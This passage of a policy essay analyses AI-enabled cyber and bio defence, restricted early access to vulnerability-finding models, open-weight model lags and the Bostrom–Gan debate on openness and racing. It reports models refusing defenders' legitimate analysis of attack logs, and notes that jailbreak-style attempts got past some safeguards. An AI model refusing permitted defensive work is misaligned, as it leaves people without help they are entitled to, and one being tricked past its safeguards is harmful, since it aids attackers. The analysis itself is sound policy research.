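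This history only partly supports Jervis. Both countries kept adding warheads to their missiles through the 1970s, so limiting shields didn't end the arms race. They also had good reasons besides reassurance to give up shields, since the systems of the time were expensive and unreliable. When the United States left the treaty in June 2002, Russia responded by abandoning another arms agreement, but both arsenals kept shrinking for years. In 2018, Vladimir Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal, but he had an interest in blaming Washington, and Russia might have developed some of them anyway. Missile defence probably did add to the rivalry, but much more slowly than we would expect from the simple arithmetic.

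### Air filters, vaccines and software flaws

Most proposed protections against AI misuse are much less threatening than a missile shield. But each could help an attacker in some circumstances, and what would reassure a rival depends on the measure.

| Protective measure | How it could help an attacker | What could reassure a rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air cleaning | Shields the attacker's own people from a germ it releases | Use in ordinary schools and offices, where it also reduces flu |
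| Vaccines | Immunise the attacker's side in advance | A published design and shared doses |
| Software patching | Closes a hole at home that the attacker still exploits abroad | Release of the patch to every user |
| AI tools that find software flaws | Find ways into the rival's systems | Prompt reports to the makers of the software |

Air cleaning comes closest to the safest of Jervis's categories. It takes years to install, anyone can inspect it, and protection against natural diseases is reason enough to buy it. Filters would also help a country that wanted to start an epidemic, but they would prevent only some infections among its own people.

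Vaccines are harder to judge because the research can look like weapons work. A scientist who tests a vaccine against a dangerous germ may need to grow the germ first. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows such work for protective purposes. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme under the cover of civilian institutes. A rival has reason to worry about a large stockpile of vaccine against a germ that nobody has seen in nature, but much less reason to worry about a factory that can quickly make many vaccines, especially if the designs are public.

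AI tools that find software flaws are close to the opposite extreme, because attackers and defenders search for flaws in the same way and differ only in what they do with them. If an American laboratory reports a flaw in widely used software to its maker, Chinese users get the repair too. If the laboratory patches only American systems, China can reasonably suspect that someone is keeping the flaw as a weapon. Public patches also create a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, then attack users who are slow to update.

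Keeping a vaccine design secret from a rival makes the programme look more like preparation for war, a drawback the builder may overlook.

Even a measure that looks peaceful may reveal little about a state's intentions. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) describes a disagreement between defensive realists, who hold that a state can sometimes infer a rival's intentions from its military posture, and offensive realists, who think this is hopeless because of the incentives aggressors have. A country planning an attack would want to look harmless, and it could buy air filters as easily as any other country.

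Suppose American officials think China is 40% likely to be careful, and in the stag hunt they will be careful themselves only if that estimate exceeds 50%. If 90% of careful governments and 80% of aggressive ones would install air cleaning, seeing China install it raises the estimate only to 43%. Suppose instead that 80% of careful governments but only 20% of aggressive ones would report the software flaws they find. Seeing China report flaws raises the estimate to 73%, which is enough. Air cleaning is the more innocent technology, but reporting flaws is better evidence, because an aggressor that reported them would give up weapons it wanted to keep. However, outsiders can see only the flaws a government reports, not how many it has kept secret.

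### The balance shifts as both sides invest

All of this assumes that it makes sense to say whether attack or defence has the advantage. Critics had complained that nobody agreed on what the offense-defense balance was or could measure it. In reply, *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) proposed defining it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's deployed forces. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

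But *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that the ratio may change if both sides spend more. A wall along half of a border is easy to walk around, so a wall along all of it is much more than twice as useful. France didn't extend its Maginot Line of fortifications along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and German forces took advantage of the gap in 1940. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, the defence would plausibly have done better.

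Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. As both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. Early on, extra investment helps the attacker find gaps that the defender hasn't covered, but eventually the defender covers nearly all of them. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence works this way, though defence against drone swarms might.

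A calculation much simpler than their models reproduces the pattern for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Average number of usable flaws | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
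| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | Almost 100% |
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

If AI raises the share of flaws that attackers and defenders each find from 1% to 50%, software becomes far less safe, but at 99.9% it becomes safer than it was at the start. This supports the view that more capable AI will eventually favour defenders, but it also suggests a dangerous period before then. Defenders have to find nearly every flaw, since even at 99% the attacker is more likely than not to have a way in. The calculation assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find immediately and everywhere, which the owners of a waterworks can't do.

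Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this kind of scaling to matter more as AI increases the number of flaws people can find and robotics increases the number of weapons they can deploy. Nobody can therefore settle whether AI favours defence by looking at today's attacks. The answer may differ between software and biology, and may change from this year to next.

Moving the balance towards defence may not always help, either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because cheap forces are enough to keep the peace, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must spend heavily on deterrence and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be quick and less costly. If the model is right, protection that only reduces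 a very large attack advantage to a moderate one could leave states worse off than before.

That conclusion probably doesn't carry over to pandemics. A war can be short because one army defeats another, but an epidemic doesn't end that way, and even partial protection such as air cleaning slows its spread. The conclusion is more worrying for weapons and cyberattacks between states, where half-built defences could lead both sides to spend more on getting through them.

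The software calculation assumes that attackers and defenders improve at the same rate. If defenders can find 99% of the flaws while attackers can still find only 50%, the average number of usable flaws falls from 25 to 0.5. The dangerous period would then depend more on who gets to use AI first than on how powerful it becomes.

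## Should defenders get a powerful model before everyone else?

A developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use a powerful model first. Defenders can then find and repair flaws in their own software before the model, or an equivalent, becomes widely available. Security researchers have long done something similar with individual flaws. They tell the software's maker about a flaw privately and wait before publishing it, so that users have time to install a patch before attackers learn about the flaw. By convention, the wait is 90 days, or about 45 days from the release of a patch if the maker finishes one early (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

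A head start with a model is harder to manage. The model may reveal thousands of flaws in many programs, so many organisations have to act at once. The developer also can't be sure how long the head start will last, because a rival may release an equivalent model.

### Who has to wait?

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Daniel Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a substitute. A state agency might steal the model, copy its abilities by training on its outputs, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign equivalent, but a small hospital probably won't do any of these things.

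Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute for the withheld model at a constant yearly rate. The illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. At these rates, attackers find a substitute first 58% of the time. Withholding the model therefore gives attackers an advantage, which Commey calls "access inversion".

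The next table shows each group's chance of having the capability after one year at these rates. It assumes that opportunistic attackers, such as petty criminals, can't find a substitute.

| Group | If the developer withholds the model | If it releases the model | Gain from release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 100% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
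| Opportunistic attackers | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

Release helps defenders more than it helps state hackers, but it helps petty criminals most, so access inversion can't justify release by itself. Releasing open weights is also irreversible, and many defenders who could download a model would never use it. The model may be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, it is five times as useful to attackers, so release helps them more than it helps defenders, even though attackers find substitutes four times as fast.

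Commey compares four policies: permanent restriction, a defender head start followed by public release, immediate release of open weights with safeguards, and immediate release with almost no safeguards. With Commey's illustrative numbers, a head start of 1.72 years does best. Among 2,048 other combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards do best in 44%, a head start in 31%, permanent restriction in 18%, and release with almost no safeguards in 7%.

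I wouldn't use these percentages to choose a policy, because they aren't probabilities and they depend heavily on the range of inputs. Permanent restriction comes out best only 8% of the time in a narrower range and 32% in a wider one. The model is more useful for deciding what to measure, starting with two things nobody has good figures for: how long attackers need to find a substitute and how long defenders need to turn access into protection.

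### The chance that a head start works

Defenders need to finish their repairs before the developer releases the model to everyone and before attackers find a substitute for it. Let *m* be the yearly rate at which defenders finish, *s* the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *w* the number of years defenders have the model before its general release.

The chance that defenders finish in a tiny interval d*t* at time *t* is *m*e^(−*mt*) d*t*. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at that time is e^(−*st*). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from 0 to *w* gives

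chance of success = *m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*w*)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose the window is six months and defenders need six months on average, so *w* = 0.5 and *m* = 2. With Commey's illustrative *s* of 0.95, the chance of success is 0.68 × 0.77, or about 52%.

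| Average time to deploy protection | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | Window never closes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| 6 months | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 12 months | 20% | 32% | 44% | 51% |

Doubling the window raises the chance from 52% to 64%, while halving the deployment time raises it from 52% to 74%. A developer with money to spend may therefore do more good by paying for repairs than by holding the model back longer. Commey suggests tying public release to milestones such as tested patches, rather than to a date.

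The formula describes one typical defender. If 1,000 waterworks each have a 52% chance of finishing in time, about 480 will probably miss the deadline, and an attacker willing to target any waterworks can pick one of those. A head start works better for software that everyone shares, because one company's patch can protect all the users who install it. The formula also leaves out the risk of leaks. Giving the model to more defenders protects more systems but creates more places from which someone could steal it.

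### Anthropic's restricted release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The defenders were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, according to Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology*. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

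The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Anthropic model. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself and published the following counts on 22 May.

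| Stage | Serious flaws in open-source software |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked.)

Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Most of the reports were recent, and Anthropic thinks it missed some patches. But several maintainers said they were badly overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. They patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model, so defenders could fix many flaws without Mythos Preview.

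These are Anthropic's own figures, and they count flaws rather than attacks prevented, but they are still good evidence that finding flaws was no longer the main obstacle. People had to check the flaws, write patches and persuade users to install them, and early access to a model helps with only part of that work.

Most defenders did not get early access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 organisations with access in June were at most 0.1% of that group, although many of them wrote software that the others use.

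Anthropic set no end date for the restrictions. In June, it released Claude Fable 5, a related model that blocked cyber work useful for both attack and defence. Access to its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, remained limited to selected defenders. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available, but defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost it without warning.

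Mythos 5 was available again by August, when Anthropic widened its use without giving people direct access. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers could have the model scan their code and send back a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they couldn't ask it to write an attack. The company also offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which comes closer to addressing the main bottleneck.

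### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a programme with two tiers of access for different defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models with looser safeguards, for work such as reviewing code and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security research. On OpenAI's own test of advanced, high-risk requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, GPT-5.6 Sol complied 2% of the time with Blue access, while Red's specialised model complied 95% of the time.

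OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra more tightly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI said a small group of testers would get Astra first for advanced security work and Daybreak Blue members would follow, but it gave no date. Fortune (2026) reports that the group includes the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't check whether the most exposed defenders were among them.

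OpenAI has reported several repairs from the wider programme. Google fixed a serious Chrome flaw that a GPT-5.6 model had found. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says that the EU's cyber agency found four flaws in software used across EU institutions, all of which now have fixes. A Polish team used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in router software, then confirmed that the maker's fixes stopped attacks the team had observed. OpenAI credits these repairs to other models or doesn't say which model was used, so they are weak evidence about Astra's testers.

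In November, OpenAI gave a limited number of Red customers a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports two accounts of the model's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many of the world's servers. In one, the model developed exploits for 948 flaws, and the owners patched all of them. In the other, OpenAI prepared patches for 948 potential issues, which is a weaker claim. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per issue, so the cost of finding flaws is unlikely to be the main constraint.

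Some researchers in the Blue tier complain that its limits leave them worse off than attackers who remove the guardrails from open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) also reports that frontier models often refuse defenders' requests. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's team asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the records contained real attack code. Commey recounts that the team finished the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

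Both companies also have commercial reasons to restrict access. OpenAI sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune. Hindustan Times compares Anthropic's announcement to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI called too dangerous to release in 2019 and then published in full about nine months later. It is reasonable to suspect commercial motives, but the danger is better documented this time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed.

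### How long does the window stay open?

AISI calls the gap between closed and open-weight models a "preparation time" for defenders. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In a simulated attack on a company's network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and weaker in the simulation, but a long run cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for the Claude models. Safeguards did little to slow the testers down.

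Suppose attackers can get nothing useful until an open-weight model catches up. Then *s* is 0 and *w* is the open-weight model's lag. If defenders need six months on average, their chance of finishing in time is 49% with a lag of four months and 69% with a lag of seven. If attackers can also find substitutes by other means, such as theft, at a rate of 0.95 a year, the chances fall to 42% and 56%.

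A four-month window is also short because ordinary disclosure gives the maker 90 days to patch a flaw. If a researcher reports a flaw on the first day and the maker takes all 90 days, users have about a month left to install the patch. If the researcher finds the flaw in the second month, users may have no time at all.

AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 in late July, less than four months after Mythos Preview launched. AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. This is consistent with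 a lag of more than four months, but doesn't show how much longer.

### What a rival does to the window

Anthropic had a serious competitor within about a month. On 7 May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cited a source who considered GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, roughly as capable as Mythos. AISI also found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks.

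Defenders still kept their head start, because OpenAI also limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to people it had vetted. Its release gave more defenders access without giving attackers the unguarded version. A single developer could end that head start by releasing an equivalent model without effective safeguards.

In Commey's model, competition between developers can leave defenders better off even if it helps attackers get a substitute sooner. The model adds up the rates at which attackers could get a substitute through independent routes. Suppose two more developers enter the market and each adds 0.5 a year to the attackers' rate of 0.95. With a six-month window and six-month deployment, defenders' chance of success falls from 52% to 44%. If competition for defenders' business also halves deployment time, that chance rises to 64%.

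There are some signs of this useful kind of competition. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in cheaper access, training and technical help for defenders of essential services. That is ten times Anthropic's original offer of free use, although both figures depend partly on how the companies price their own products.

Both companies also reduced the commercial cost of giving defenders a head start by restricting only the dangerous abilities, so other customers could use the rest of the model without a long delay. But this works only if the safeguards hold. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick Astra into harmful cyber work, the model refused 91.5% of requests. Other safeguards may catch some of the remaining 8.5%, but an attacker who gets past all of them can use the restricted abilities without waiting for a rival's release.

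The US government could have made early warnings less dependent on the companies' choices. Trump was expected to sign an executive order letting the government share AI-discovered flaws with critical institutions before a model's public release. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the signing was reportedly postponed at the last minute because Trump and the technology industry objected. In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that shares such flaws with defenders, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone repairs them.

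### Would it work for biology?

When a model finds a software flaw, defenders learn what to repair, whereas discovering how to make a virus more dangerous doesn't make anyone immune to it. Scientists could use the model to design a vaccine, but trials and manufacturing would still take most of the time, as they did for Covid-19.

Attackers are slower too, because they need a laboratory, materials and practice as well as a model. Suppose protection takes two years on average and attackers need five years before they can use the capability, so *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2. A six-month head start has only a 21% chance of success, and a three-year head start has a 63% chance. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate why a window long enough for software might be far too short for vaccines.

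Anthropic already offers a form of selective access in biology. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that approved life-science organisations can use a model, released in November 2026, that lacks the biology safeguards on its public counterpart. This may help them with medical research, but it gives defenders a head start only if they use it to build protection. Much of that protection, including air cleaning and stockpiles of protective equipment, doesn't require access to a dangerous model.

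A three-year window would be five to nine times as long as the lag AISI measured in cyber. The lag in biology could be different, and AISI warns against applying its results to other fields. But unless the lag in biology is much longer, a head start there would require every capable developer, including those that publish open weights, to keep the dangerous abilities out of reach for years.

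## Does open development ease the race or tighten it?

Publishing a model's weights ends any head start for defenders, because attackers can download the model the same day. The effect on the race is less obvious. Sharing one company's findings helps others catch up, which could make the leader hurry, but if everyone always has the same knowledge, nobody can win by hurrying. Nick Bostrom and Li Gan reach opposite conclusions, largely because they imagine different kinds of openness.

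### What can a developer open?

Companies often call a model open when they have released only its weights, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Someone who downloads open weights can run and modify the model, but doesn't get the full recipe for training a better one.

A developer can also publish its safety methods, its test results or its plans. Bostrom judged most of these separately in 2017.

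| What a developer opens | What others can do with it | Bostrom's view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research findings and code | Build a similar system, if they have the computing power | Good in the near term, risky near the end of a race |
| Model weights | Run and modify the finished system | Not on his list |
| Safety methods | Make their own systems safer | Good, unless they give away too much else |
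| Information about capability | Prepare for what is coming, or see how close a rival is | Mixed |
| Goals and plans | Decide whether to trust the developer | Generally good |

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, divides the top row further. She considers papers and data less dangerous than code, because rebuilding a working system from a paper alone is hard. She also suggests that a developer could publish the code that defines an AI system's objective but withhold the code that pursues it. Outsiders could then check what the system is for without being able to run it.

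Bostrom's and Gan's arguments about the race concern findings and code. The public dispute in 2026 is mostly about model weights, so neither argument applies to it directly.

### How openness could take away the leader's time

Bostrom's main worry is that openness brings competitors closer together. If they all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them can build something close to the best system.

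In his example, the safety work takes six months after the rest of the system is finished. A leader that secrecy has put eight months ahead can finish this work and still be two months ahead. But if openness has cut the lead to two months, a rival can overtake the leader with four months of safety work left.

A close race also discourages developers from choosing a safer but weaker design. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could use the slow version while it looked for a faster safe design or negotiated a global agreement, but a developer with a rival close behind would lose its lead if it did the same.

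Adding competitors also makes it more likely that at least one is careless. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty.

Openness has advantages too. One group can less easily monopolise the benefits of AI, and outsiders can look for dangers that the developer has missed. Bostrom thinks safety work may gain more from outside scrutiny than other research does, because a team can more easily fool itself about whether its system is safe than about whether it works. He is less convinced that many AI systems would keep one another in check, since systems built from the same shared code could all have the same flaw.

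He also thinks openness could ease the race, because developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity, so the lower enmity that comes from sharing benefits could offset a shorter lead. If openness halves both the lead and enmity, safety stays the same. Openness makes the leader safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

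Openness can reduce enmity between rivals only if they believe that the sharing will continue. Bostrom points out that a developer could publish freely now and stop before the dangerous stage, which would give the world the early benefits of openness without tightening the final race. But a developer that keeps the option to stop can't convincingly promise to share advanced AI.

### How openness could remove the reason to hurry

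Gan considers a more extreme kind of openness, in which every company publishes its capability findings at once. All the companies then share the same frontier and reach advanced AI on the same day.

Let *z* be the average share of computing power that *N* companies spend on capability research. The shared frontier arrives at time *T*(*z*), and the total hazard on the way is *H*(*z*). With a discount rate *r*, each company's expected payoff is proportional to

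e^(−*H*(*z*)) × e^(−*rT*(*z*)).

The prize for winning is missing from this expression because nobody can get ahead, so each company has a 1/*N* chance of winning whatever it does. If one company raises its own research share by a small amount d*x*, the average rises by d*x*/*N*. The proportional change in its payoff is

(d*x*/*N*) × (*r* × months saved − hazard added),

where both effects are per unit of *z*. The company stops speeding up when the hazard added per month saved equals *r*. The common rule that maximises their joint profit stops at the same point.

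The 1/*N* cancels because it applies to both the gain and the danger. In an ordinary race, a company moves its own arrival date by the full amount but counts only its own share of the danger it adds for everyone. Under complete openness, the company no longer has this reason to go too fast.

In Gan's main case, complete openness cuts the risk of disaster as much as the common rule does, from 75% to 6%. The average share spent on capability research has to fall to 0.06%, but the three companies needn't all slow down equally. One could spend 0.18% while the other two spend nothing.

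Gan assumes that research has no downside apart from its effect on timing and danger. If it also cost money, each company would be tempted to let the others pay, and progress would be slower still. Economists have long worried that companies will invest too little in ideas they can't keep to themselves. The same free riding that leaves vaccines underfunded would hold back dangerous research here.

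### Where the two arguments part

In Bostrom's example, a careless rival uses the shared knowledge, adds the last piece during the leader's six-month delay, and keeps the result to itself. In Gan's model, the rival publishes the last piece too, so it gains nothing by skipping the safety work.

| Premise | Gan's open model | Bostrom's worry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of developers | Fixed, and three in the main case | Grows as outsiders catch up |
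| Publication | Complete and instant, to the end | A developer may keep the decisive step private |
| Computing power | Equal | Unequal, and more important once knowledge is shared |
| Attitude to disaster | Every company has the same stake in avoiding one | One careless developer may be enough |
| Foreign rivals | Left out | Knowledge spreads internationally |

If openness is complete, the number of developers doesn't affect Gan's result, because each company's hurdle for accepting another month of delay is always 0.25%. But another of his results shows that the number matters a lot when openness is incomplete. With private findings, the hurdle is 5.0% a month for two companies, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Suppose there are three companies, and partial openness weakens the contest for the prize but also gives a fourth the knowledge to enter. Openness then has to weaken the contest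 by about a quarter just to bring the hurdle back to 8.3%, or by almost half if three more companies enter.

This increase depends on how Gan divides the hazard among companies. He assumes that if companies keep the same research share, total hazard stays the same as more enter, so each is responsible for a smaller part. If each company's hazard stays the same instead, companies can respond to new competitors by doing less research, though total risk still rises in the cases he calculates, from one company to five.

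Gan acknowledges that delays in publishing, along with any private research, would again give companies a reason to speed up. In Gan's model, a four-month head start raises a company's odds against each rival by about 35%, and a seven-month head start raises them by about 69%.

Complete openness is also very vulnerable to a careless company. Suppose one of Gan's three companies dismisses the danger and uses 95% of its computing power, the maximum, for capability research. The most the other two can do to compensate is stop their own capability research completely, and the three companies' average is then still about 32%. By Gan's formula, the takeoff period lasts about 21 months at that level, compared with 69 under the common rule. Judging by his figures for research shares of 25% and 50%, the risk of disaster is between 66% and 75%.

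Unequal computing power weakens both arguments. A company with ten times as many chips as its rivals can turn the same published findings into a working model sooner, so Gan's contest doesn't disappear. But small developers can't turn those findings into an advanced system, which leaves fewer careless competitors than Bostrom feared. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) supports this second point, arguing that smaller developers lack the computing power to start a cycle of AI improving itself, and that the leading companies' internal models are far ahead. Its author works for a company that serves open-weight models.

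A foreign company could read everything the others publish and keep its own findings private. It would then be ahead by whatever it had added, and the others would again have a rival to fear. Gan notes that companies in one country could share their findings only with one another, but somebody would have to stop the findings from leaking abroad.

Gan's result therefore describes something closer to a binding agreement than to any developer's current policy. It still shows that secrecy about findings is part of the reason companies race. Bostrom's assumptions fit current conditions better, but he called his conclusions tentative, and he was writing about a small increase in openness when most leading developers already published their research.

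### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones. It publishes these estimates in *Open-weight models*, a dated list of its findings.

| Published | What Epoch compared | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
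| October 2026 | Cyber capability | 6–7 months |

The general figures use an index that combines many tests. Between the two measurements, the average gap rose from about 7 to 8 points, which is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening. The rows for furniture and cyber measure different skills, so they don't show that the lag has since grown to seven months.

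These lags are far too long to count as the instant publication Gan describes, but they are short for a leader that needs six months for safety work. If the leader stopped and open-weight developers kept up their speed, the open-weight developers would catch up after four months in general capability and after six or seven in cyber. However, the lags compare released models, and a company may have a better one that it hasn't released.

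Open-weight developers may not be the leader's main concern, however. In Epoch AI's index for the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 152. Even the uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 overlap, but the leader's closest competitors were probably other companies with closed models. In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety depends on the gap to the team in second place, so an open-weight model in fourth place would make little difference unless it helped another team move up.

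Publishing findings could affect the leaders more than publishing weights, because the findings could help one of those close competitors. Epoch's estimate of the lag can't capture this effect. It also can't show whether open-weight developers are only a few months behind because of openness, or because of money, talent and what they learn from closed models.

### Why do companies give models away?

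A company that is behind has less to lose by being open. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a developer that seeks only profit and faces competition over two periods. If the developer is sure to lose in the second period, it earns the most by opening its AI model as far as possible in the first.

The histories of OpenAI and Meta support Bostrom's warning that developers can reverse openness. OpenAI said at its founding in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish code (Björkegren 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*). It released GPT-1's weights freely, released GPT-2 in stages and kept GPT-3 closed. The company cited the danger of misuse, while some observers noted that secrecy began when the models became commercially useful. Meta gave away its Llama models from 2023, but released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026. Neither company's motives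 are certain.

American companies that favour open weights mostly cite benefits to the public. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 of them, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, they acknowledged the risks but argued that open models are more transparent, make advanced AI more accessible and help people find and fix vulnerabilities.

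Some of the signers also have a commercial interest in openness. Nvidia makes chips that can run anybody's model, and Microsoft and Google rent out computing power. Bostrom makes the general point that a company can profit from giving away one product if that increases demand for another. He adds that openness helps with recruitment, because researchers like to publish and build a reputation.

Chinese developers now publish most of the leading open-weight models. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) judges that this has suited both the country's AI industry and its government. In July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". He also warned about AI in the same speech, and The Wire China suggests that limits may now be necessary. Commercial interest may explain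 the open releases as well as any national strategy does, because a Chinese company that is short of chips can't serve as many customers itself and so has a reason to let others run its model on their own computers.

If followers open their models and leaders keep theirs closed, openness helps outsiders catch up without removing the leaders' reward for staying ahead. Neither Bostrom nor Gan analyses this one-sided case in detail. It probably puts some added pressure on the leaders, and it does not ease the race the way openness does in Gan's model.

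### What investors and model builders do

Björkegren tested how bond markets responded when companies released 47 open and closed models between late 2022 and 2025. From 15 trading days before a typical closed release to 15 trading days after, the interest rate on long-term US government bonds fell by about 0.1 percentage points. Around a typical open release, it rose by about the same amount.

In theory, long-term rates should rise if investors expect enormous wealth or the end of humanity, because both make saving less worthwhile. So the pattern could mean that investors think open models make one of these outcomes more likely, or that they expect companies to borrow more to install models they can run themselves. The reaction didn't clearly depend on how capable the model was or whether a Chinese company had made it.

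The study provides little evidence about the race because it covers few releases, the rise around open ones is sometimes hard to distinguish from the trend, and release dates may coincide with other economic news. Its comparison of forecasts is slightly more relevant. Forecasters' estimates of when general AI will arrive moved by similar amounts around open and closed releases. If forecasters had thought that open releases speed up the race more, their estimates should have moved differently.

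Sharing a model doesn't end competition among the people who build on it. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, studied 66,935 modified versions of popular models on Hugging Face, where users can "like" the versions they prefer. Versions got fewer likes the later they appeared after the original model, roughly 10% fewer for a delay of 100 days. They also got about 5% fewer if twice as many versions of the same model appeared in the same week.

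The penalty for lateness may partly reflect how the researchers counted likes. They included all likes up to February 2026, so older versions had more time to collect them. Likes also don't measure quality or safety, and nobody in the study was building a frontier model. The result is still a reason for caution about Gan's model, in which equal knowledge removes the contest entirely. Everyone on Hugging Face could start from the same weights on the same day, but builders still had to compete for attention. Frontier companies with identical findings could likewise compete to release a product first.

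### Spreading power, and losing the ability to take it back

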